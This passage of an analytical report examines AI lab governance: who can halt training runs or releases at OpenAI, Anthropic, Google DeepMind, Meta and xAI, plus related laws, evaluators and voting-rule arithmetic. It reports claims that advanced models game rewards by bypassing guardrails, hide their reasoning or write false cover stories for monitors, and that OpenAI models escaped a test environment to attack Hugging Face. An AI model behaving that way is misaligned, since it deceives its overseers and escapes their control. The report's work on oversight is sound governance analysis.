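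The later departures came in May 2024, when Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Such a promise means little if executives still decide each week who gets the machines. Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her departure soon afterwards and suggested that OpenAI was sowing divisions between its teams. She shared many of the safety researchers' concerns, so research and policy staff are not always opponents.

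These departures embarrassed OpenAI but did not threaten its survival. A product team can often continue after a safety team leaves, at least for a while. In November 2023, by contrast, almost everyone who could build the product threatened to leave. Safety staff therefore have more influence if engineers outside their team will support them.

### The dispute over Brockman's political donations

In 2026, a minority of OpenAI's staff put pressure on Brockman, a senior leader, without threatening to leave. They objected to his funding of Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates for Congress who favour the AI industry. A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025, and the committee announced that the couple would give another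 $25 million in 2026.

The couple described this as a personal donation, but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had advised on setting up the committee. Obsolete quotes Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, who wrote that people there saw the committee as "the real voice of OpenAI". He added that congressional offices would describe what OpenAI wanted and then list the committee's positions. Lawmakers could therefore believe that OpenAI opposed regulation even if a researcher there favoured it.

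At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports, citing internal messages Lovely obtained, that chief strategy officer Jason Kwon showed staff a preview of the company's answer on 1 June. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), published that day, stated that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, did not direct Leading the Future and had no view into its operations. It added that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

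Some staff were pleased. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, noted that they could now show the post to congressional staff. But Transformer found that the post left out Lehane's early role, and obtained a text message from 3 May in which Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's affiliate Build American AI, listed OpenAI among his funders. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said Lehane had no current involvement.

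Ten days after the company's post, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt terrible about the distraction and that he and his wife "have no plans to donate more at this time". He made no public announcement, but *The New York Times* obtained the message and reported it on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

Seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports tighter rules for frontier AI companies, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that, and Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe gave $5,000 each. By the end of June, the main committee of Leading the Future, on the opposing side, had raised about $75.8 million, roughly a hundred times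 as much as Guardrails Alliance.

Staff at several companies gave to such groups. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Amodei donated $1 million to the committee Public First, and that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. The side that spent more did not always win. Groups in favour of AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and he narrowly lost.

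Staff pressure probably helped turn Brockman's delay in making the second donation into a refusal, but the public evidence doesn't show that it caused the delay. Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for the refusal, and Brockman's Slack message mentions the effect on staff. But Leading the Future had told the *Times* in February to expect the donation by the end of March, so it was already more than a month late when staff confronted Lehane. Employees may have complained earlier, or Brockman may have had other doubts. He said in May that he disagreed with some of the committee's spending.

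The employees' success was also limited. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million, and in October it was still spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Brockman lost no authority at OpenAI. By August he was becoming more involved at every level as the company rebuilt its leadership, according to a source cited in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

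A change in OpenAI's lobbying may matter more than the donation. After employees objected to the company's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability, OpenAI withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill. Build American AI later also endorsed the stronger bill, and Leading the Future supported the New York law that Bores had co-written. Transformer says safety-minded staff might welcome these shifts, but doesn't claim that staff caused them.

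### The Axios report of November 2026

The dispute Mills described in November was about the models themselves. Her sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that these models have been difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers have not found a technical solution for the most advanced ones.

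The sources blamed two problems. In reinforcement learning, models get better at earning rewards in ways nobody intended as they become more capable, including by bypassing safety guardrails. Monitoring has also become less reliable. Researchers used to catch rule-breaking by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced internal models now sometimes hide that reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

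This explains why the employees disagree about what to do. If training causes the problem and monitoring can't reliably detect it, withholding a model from the public fixes neither problem. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, an account of the Axios story, reports that the most worried researchers think even testing and using such models inside the company is dangerous. Others still see internal use as a workable compromise. Employees with direct knowledge of the models also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

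OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility "starts in training" and covers its own use of models as well as their release. The spokesperson added that the hardest safety work was still ahead, that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed the claims about hidden reasoning or failed containment. Neither told Mills that their company would stop training, so the employees who want that had not won by the time she published.

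The public positions of leaders and staff were closer than this might suggest. Altman had just praised his chief scientist's proposal for common limits on development, and Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether a company should act before its rivals agree to do the same.

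### The sceptics' reading

Some commentators think warnings like these serve the companies. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a hostile blog post, points out that the report appeared days after Anthropic's record share sale, while both companies were urging rivals to accept shared limits. It quotes David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accusing Anthropic's "safetyist" allies of wanting the government to control "all the models and all the chips". The worry is that established companies will shape the rules to keep competitors out, which economists call regulatory capture.

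The argument is reasonable for some of the policies. If two companies keep the strongest models to themselves and sell access only through their own products, they gain a great deal of power over everyone else, whatever their motives. The argument is weaker for a common limit on capability, which would stop the leaders before anyone behind them. It does not fit the employees who want training to end, since that would damage the business that pays them.

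The report was at best a mixed success as publicity. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time in early trading on the day it appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Shares fall for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence against the sceptics. The donations from OpenAI's researchers to Guardrails Alliance are better evidence that some staff are sincere, because the researchers used their own money to support rules that would constrain their employer. But sincere staff can be mistaken, and a company can still benefit from their warnings.

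Anonymity makes the report hard to assess. Mills does not say how many sources she had at each company or how many people want training to stop, and some of those who described that debate work outside both companies. She also does not name the models that hid their reasoning or describe the tests, so other researchers cannot check whether a "cover story" was deliberate deception or just a poor explanation. An early version of the article said that debate had "centered around" whether to train new models at all. Within hours, Mills had softened this to say that there had "been debate" about it. The change may be just copy-editing, but it makes the number of people who want training to stop even less certain.

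Some of the sources' claims have support elsewhere. OpenAI has admitted that its models broke into Hugging Face, and Hubinger gave his warning under his own name. The claims about the newest models come only from the anonymous sources. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Testimony under oath would help, but it can take years. The jury heard Sutskever in person, and Toner and Murati on video, two and a half years after the board fired Altman in 2023.

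## Who can formally stop a training run or a release?

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, and nearly lost the whole staff. Stopping a single model should require a narrower power. At the five developers compared here, an executive or a group of managers normally makes the final decision on a release, after advice from the company's employees. Directors at OpenAI and Anthropic can overrule that decision. Companies publish much less about who can stop training, even though the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

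### From test result to release at OpenAI

Suppose a new OpenAI model may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), staff first run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker might get past the refusals. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has reached that level, conclude that it has not, or ask for slower and more expensive work, such as trials by outside evaluators. It uses judgement as well as scores, so a high score alone does not determine its conclusion.

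The framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development. For both, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways harm could occur, the protection against each and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

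These are only recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so the group cannot block a release by itself. Under the framework, the group should also keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, finds the new structure more sensible than the old one but objects that OpenAI doesn't state how confident reviewers must be that the safeguards work. One reviewer could approve a release at 70% confidence and another could insist on 99%, and both would be following the policy.

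Another clause addresses racing by letting OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously what the rival has done and judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. However, a company could meet these conditions repeatedly, each time relaxing its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer.

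### The committee above OpenAI's leadership

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the company's executives. In 2024, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University (*An update on our safety & security practices*). Altman had been a member but left when the committee became independent, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

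The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a business called OpenAI Group. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, reviewed the plan for a year and obtained commitments in return for not opposing it. The committee stays with the Foundation and can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security questions, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. Kolter attends the business's board meetings as an observer rather than a director.

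Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) describes the committee as having final authority over releases, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* gives the final decision to leadership. Both descriptions can be right if leadership normally decides and the committee steps in when it disagrees. A release would then go ahead unless the committee acted, so the committee would need to hear about a doubtful model in time to stop it.

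Paul Christiano, a well-informed sceptic who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the safety committee in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would become a director of both the business and the nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation confirmed the appointment but described a smaller role. He is a director of the Foundation but only a non-voting observer on the business's board. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

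According to Jordan News, Christiano has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. So he is unlikely to approve a release out of habit, though he cannot stop one without other committee members' support.

All these bodies depend on reports that other people write. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over who now writes them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. The 2025 framework doesn't name the members of the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders can't tell how many of them answer to an executive who wants the product released.

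OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. At major launches, it publishes the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing the model, with some redactions. Employees can also report suspected violations of the policy by the company.

### Stopping training at OpenAI

The commitments to the attorneys general refer specifically to halting releases. Control over training comes mainly from OpenAI's safety-case procedure of September 2026, in which the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, all OpenAI employees, can each refuse approval. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes an emergency rule under which OpenAI automatically halts a flagged process if nobody clears the alert within 30 minutes.

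OpenAI's rules for Critical models should be its strictest, but they were unfinished when the company first needed them. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might already have reached that level for cybersecurity. eWeek reported the next day that OpenAI was still rewriting its rules.

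### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who makes sure the company follows its safety policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the role in 2024. Under the 2025 version of the policy, technical staff tested a model and wrote reports on its capabilities and safeguards. Kaplan and Amodei then decided whether the safeguards were enough and informed the board. The officer was also responsible for approving relevant decisions about training, a duty that OpenAI's framework does not assign to anyone in similar terms. But Kaplan and Amodei were both founders with a large financial stake in the company.

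Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards fell short. The new version relies on Risk Reports, in which the company regularly sets out the dangers its models pose and argues that its protections are adequate. Amodei links to a redacted report from August 2026 in his September essay. Outsiders can criticise the argument in a Risk Report, but the report doesn't by itself require anyone to stop a training run.

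Anthropic's board controls the company's scaling policy. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post about the first version, the board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a small group of people with no financial interest in Anthropic, and its main power is to choose some of the company's directors. It was designed to choose more of them over time, until it had chosen a majority of the board.

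An early critic, commenting under a copy of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, doubted that this would matter, noting that the Trust had appointed only one director when it could have appointed three of five, and that no trustee had technical expertise in AI. The first complaint is out of date, since directors chosen by the Trust became a majority in April 2026. The second matters more as models become harder to understand, although trustees can choose directors who have the expertise they lack.

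Even if it has chosen a majority of the board, the Trust has only indirect power over a model. It would have to persuade those directors, who do not take orders from it, to instruct or replace the chief executive. That could take weeks, and a training run could finish in the meantime. Anthropic also designed the Trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

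### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google gives the decision to committees. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, and lower alert thresholds that give early warning. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff write a response plan for approval by a suitable corporate body. Google's 2025 policy lists three examples of such bodies, which are the AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council in Google's trust and safety organisation. A model at a critical level also needs an approved safety case before general release. In September 2025, Google extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The policy doesn't specify which council decides in a particular case,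 so an employee with a concern might not know whom to persuade.

Meta made the most explicit promise about training. Its February 2025 framework commits the company to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, such as a major biological attack, if the company cannot reduce the risk. A leadership team reviews the evidence and can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more protection. The word "uniquely" weakens the promise in a race, because if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model would no longer be the only way to cause the catastrophe.

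xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relied more on numbers in its framework of August 2025. For example, it wanted its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Each risk has an "owner" on the staff. If xAI learned of an imminent threat, it might shut down a system temporarily. A risk owner who disagreed with Musk would have no committee or independent director to appeal to under the policy.

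| Company | Who assesses and recommends | Who decides on a release | Who can overrule | Power over training | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Safety and Security Committee | Senior research and safety staff can each refuse a safety case | Test results and reasons at major launches |
| Anthropic | Technical staff and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and the officer | Board, most of it chosen by the Trust | The officer approved relevant training decisions under the 2025 policy | Redacted Risk Reports |
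| Google DeepMind | Safety researchers | One or more internal councils | Senior management | Councils review some large-scale internal use; no specific power to stop a run | Reports on released models |
| Meta | Specialist reviewers | Leadership team | No separate body | Promise to stop if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe | Framework and model reports |
| xAI | Risk owners | Management | No separate body | Possible temporary shutdown in an emergency | Framework and model reports |

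The entries for Google, Meta and xAI are based on their 2025 policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, lists a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before safeguards are ready as a shared feature. Someone has to be able to enforce such a commitment against the people running the project. OpenAI comes closest to this for releases, because its committee's powers rest on commitments to two state officials as well as on company policy. None of the five companies gives anyone outside management, except the full board, a comparable power over training.

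### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The law lets each company choose its own decision-makers and does not require a board committee or anyone with a veto. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small relative to Anthropic's third-quarter earnings of about $1 million every eight minutes. The better reason to comply is that a company that ignores its published framework gives prosecutors a clear case.

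OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, assigns such duties under Californian law to OpenAI OpCo LLC and those under the European rules to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. Material changes to the document go to both the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI has to publish its reasons within 30 days. The document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who approves a deployment, so the new law added accountability without changing who approves deployments.

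The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to meet their binding duties under the EU AI Act, is more specific. Signatories must assign named levels of the organisation responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring the managers, and giving independent assurance that the arrangements work. They also promise to proceed with developing or releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This makes the code the broadest of these legal texts on training, though the company still makes that judgement itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission can fine developers for breaking the AI Act and, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

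New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers first passed a version that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law instead follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits of whether a developer follows its own framework. An auditor could report that a company had skipped a required review, but would not decide whether the company could train the model.

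### Internal audit and ethics boards

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argues that frontier developers should adopt the three lines of defence, a structure used by banks and other large companies. Teams that build and sell a product are responsible for controlling its risks. Separate risk and compliance staff advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors check both groups' work and report to the board instead of to the executives they are checking.

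At OpenAI, the training team belongs to the first line and the Safety Advisory Group resembles the second. Suppose the safety case for a training run relies on an automatic stop. The training team describes the stop, and risk staff judge whether it would be adequate. An internal auditor would instead test the stop by triggering a false alarm at three in the morning and timing how long the run takes to halt. Such a drill might have exposed the failure in September, when OpenAI's run continued for two and a half hours after someone began investigating.

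Schuett also argues that internal audit would give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers somewhere to report concerns. He accepts that it would add friction, that executives could capture it, and that it would fail if auditors lacked the skill to recognise bad practice. The last problem is especially serious at an AI company, where those who best understand a training run are usually conducting it. The case for internal audit rests mostly on experience in other industries, because frontier developers have published almost nothing about how it works for them.

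An ethics board is a group, often of outsiders, that advises a company on particular projects or decides about them. Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier identify five choices in how an AI company could design one: the board's responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. For a decision about pausing, the most important of these is whether the board's decisions are binding. A board with binding powers can stop a project, but this gives executives a reason to limit its mandate. Executives are more likely to show sensitive material to an advisory board, since they can ignore its advice.

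Two past ethics boards show how weak such bodies can be. Google announced an outside AI council in 2019 and dissolved it after about a week, when employees and others objected to some of its members. Axon, which makes Taser weapons, kept its board for longer. In 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Within weeks, Axon's chief executive publicly proposed using such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations influenced the company more than the vote, which the board had no power to enforce.

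### How far have embedded evaluators got?

Outside evaluators usually test a finished model for a few days or weeks. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and notice, for example, that staff had raised an alert threshold because alerts were delaying the run. The evaluators Amodei proposes would have no veto, but they would see if executives broke a safety commitment.

Anthropic committed to this design in September 2026. Amodei writes that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. By then, he had also made them one of his five proposed principles for legislation.

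Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match the commitment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that the company signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November and has linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The terms in the table come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

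| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
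| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

The assessors' access includes unreleased models, training data and conversations with researchers. Apollo also has better publication terms than an ordinary contractor. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot ask it to remove a finding for being unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

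Conversations with employees are harder to use. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that somebody had switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish that. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of employee-like access. The assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and the engagements are short. None of the four projects covers the main job in Amodei's proposal, which is to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a wider survey of misalignment and had asked to analyse internal incidents.

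Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week there. All three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point. The engagements could still lead to something closer to the original promise. OpenAI calls them a first phase, and it and Transluce intend to hold an eight-week follow-up in early 2027 with more access, including information about how test results affect release decisions.

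Evaluators who depend on a company's permission also have a reason to soften their criticism, because the company might not invite them back after harsh findings. A law guaranteeing access would reduce that pressure, as would a right to report directly to the board's safety committee or a regulator. Direct reporting also matters because an evaluator without a veto can't stop a training run or release unless its report reaches someone who has one.

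### Do these bodies ever refuse?

Sceptics argue that a committee appointed by management will rarely say no to it. Its members rely on executives for information and often for their jobs, and they may come to see refusing as a failure to solve the problem. If this is right, elaborate procedures mainly give an approval more authority than it deserves.

In 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed pretraining, which is evidence that commercial pressure does not always prevail. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that its training pause was costly when it could not know whether rivals followed comparable standards. Anthropic told TechCrunch that no safety incident had prompted its delay.

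However, these decisions are weak evidence that the committees are independent. The companies present them as company decisions, and neither has publicly described its oversight committee or board blocking a model that executives wanted to release. Perhaps no committee has ever needed to block one. A strong committee might also record few refusals, because staff who expect it to reject a weak case would improve the case or drop the project before submitting it.

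Companies could make the two explanations easier to tell apart by publishing the number of safety cases that reviewers approved unchanged, the number they sent back and the number that teams withdrew. A reviewer who approved all 50 cases unchanged would look very different from one who sent back 15, even if neither had issued a final refusal. Outsiders would still need to see a few examples, since a reviewer could send back 15 cases over missing paperwork.

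Executives can also bypass a reviewer, as Altman did with the internal safety board according to Murati's disputed account. A committee is easiest to bypass when the person who wants the release also decides whether the committee needs to review it. The *Preparedness Framework* partly addresses this by letting the Safety Advisory Group decide whether the policy covers a model when that is unclear, but the group has to know that the model exists.

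The Hugging Face attack exposed a larger gap, because it happened before there was a release to block. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from experimental models during training and testing, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped their test environment. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI has since tightened its test environments and monitoring.

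California is suing OpenAI for a court order that would require it to test and develop its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026). The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had helped to strengthen a year earlier. If California wins, a judge could directly enforce limits on training, whatever OpenAI's leadership or committees had approved.

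## Which decision rules suit a choice about pausing?

After naming the people who may stop work on a model, a company still has to decide how many of them must object. Under executive decision after advice, reviewers advise and one executive or a small group of managers decides. Under majority rule, work stops if more than half of the reviewers object. Under unanimity to proceed, work continues only if every reviewer approves, and under a single veto, any reviewer can stop it.

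Requiring unanimity to proceed and allowing any one reviewer to veto give the same result when everyone votes. They differ when a reviewer is on holiday or has not read the file, because a missing vote holds up the project under unanimity but lets it continue under a single veto. Unanimity is therefore the more cautious rule for a training run, which can change before busy reviewers have read the reports on it.

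### Five reviewers and two kinds of mistake

Suppose five reviewers judge each model independently, and each flags an unsafe model with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.1. If any one reviewer can stop a model, the rule catches 99.8% of unsafe models, because the chance that all five miss one is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The rule also stops 41% of safe models, because the chance that all five pass one is only 0.9⁵, or 59%. The table gives the results for every possible threshold.

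| Flags needed to stop the work | Unsafe models caught | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (single veto) | 99.8% | 41% |
| 2 | 97% | 8% |
| 3 (majority) | 84% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 53% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.001% |

An executive who judged as well as any one reviewer and ignored the others would catch 70% of unsafe models and stop 10% of safe ones. The majority rule and the two-flag rule both catch more unsafe models and stop fewer safe ones.

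The best rule depends on how much worse it is to let an unsafe model through than to stop a safe one. If 100 out of 1,000 models are unsafe, a majority rule lets through 16 unsafe models and stops 8 safe ones. A two-flag rule lets through 3 unsafe models and stops 73 safe ones, which is about five extra mistaken stops for each extra unsafe model caught. A single veto lets through fewer than one unsafe model on average but stops 369 safe ones, or about 104 extra mistaken stops for each further unsafe model caught.

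Of these three rules, the majority rule is best if missing an unsafe model is less than about 5 times as bad as a mistaken stop. The two-flag rule is best between 5 and 104 times, and the single veto is best above that. For example, if a mistaken stop costs $100 million, a single veto is the best of the three only if an unsafe model does more than about $10.4 billion of damage on average. The thresholds would rise to about 55 and 1,150 times if only 1 in 100 models were unsafe.

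A company has no reason to use the same rule for every risk, because a model that might cause a catastrophe could easily exceed even the higher figures, while one that might embarrass the company with rude answers would not. The company can also make mistaken stops less disruptive. For example, one flag could stop a run for 72 hours while reviewers look for more evidence, and it could take two flags to keep it stopped.

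These error rates are invented. A company could estimate its own by mixing deliberately flawed safety cases in with real ones and counting how many each reviewer caught. The rates would probably change with the rule, because people may hesitate to flag a model if their flag alone will stop it. If each reviewer flagged only 40% of unsafe models and 2% of safe ones, a single veto would catch 92% of the unsafe models and stop 10% of the safe ones. That is slightly worse on both counts than the two-flag rule with reviewers who speak freely. Executives may also be more inclined to appoint someone agreeable if the post carries a veto.

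### When reviewers make the same mistake

Five reviewers do better than one because they make different mistakes. Suppose instead that for half of the models, all five rely on the same test report and reach the same verdict, which is only as likely to be right as a single reviewer's. If any one reviewer can veto a model, the panel then catches 85% of unsafe models instead of 99.8%. The share that gets through rises from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 7, and doubling the panel to ten people would still catch only 85%.

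OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. Five reviewers who had read only those test results could all have approved the model in good faith.

Shared incentives have a similar effect. Senior managers who own shares in the same company and answer to the same chief executive may all hesitate over the same expensive pause. OpenAI's September guidelines are meant to change that incentive. 卜 reports that managers in charge of a training run would be held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and their response to incidents. thezvi would rather vary the reviewers by adding the board and ordinary technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold all the vetoes.

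Outside assessors, such as the four working with OpenAI, can have separate incentives and provide separate evidence. Their findings would make reviewers less likely to share the same errors only if some reviewers relied on those findings instead of OpenAI's own tests.

### The burden of proof and the Challenger launch

A voting rule determines how many people must object, while the burden of proof determines what each person should do when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight.

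On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. The forecast was for freezing weather, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between the booster's sections. They wanted to wait until the O-rings were at least as warm as on the coldest flight so far, 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the data, because O-rings had also been damaged on a flight at 75°F (24°C).

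Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. One of them told the vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend a launch, without giving the engineers a vote. A booster joint failed the next day, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

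Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission investigating the accident that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Normally, he said, they had to prove that a launch was safe. The engineers could not prove it was unsafe in one evening, partly because they had not compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones. The commission later did so and found O-ring damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, compared with 3 of the 20 warmer flights. Nobody could have proved that evening that the joints would seal near freezing either, so the usual burden of proof would have kept Challenger on the ground.

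The burden of proof matters most when the probability of disaster is neither very high nor very low. If the evidence suggests a 20% chance, engineers who must prove danger will lose the argument, and so will managers who must prove safety. When a disaster would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, going ahead makes sense only if the probability of disaster is below about 1%. The burden of proof should therefore fall on the people who want to proceed.

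In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA's managers thought they were following their normal rules, which required engineers to support any claim with numbers. She also argues that, over several years, the managers had accepted a little more O-ring damage each time a shuttle returned safely. If she is right, reversing the burden of proof helps less when an organisation has already come to tolerate more risk.

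### Safety cases for training runs

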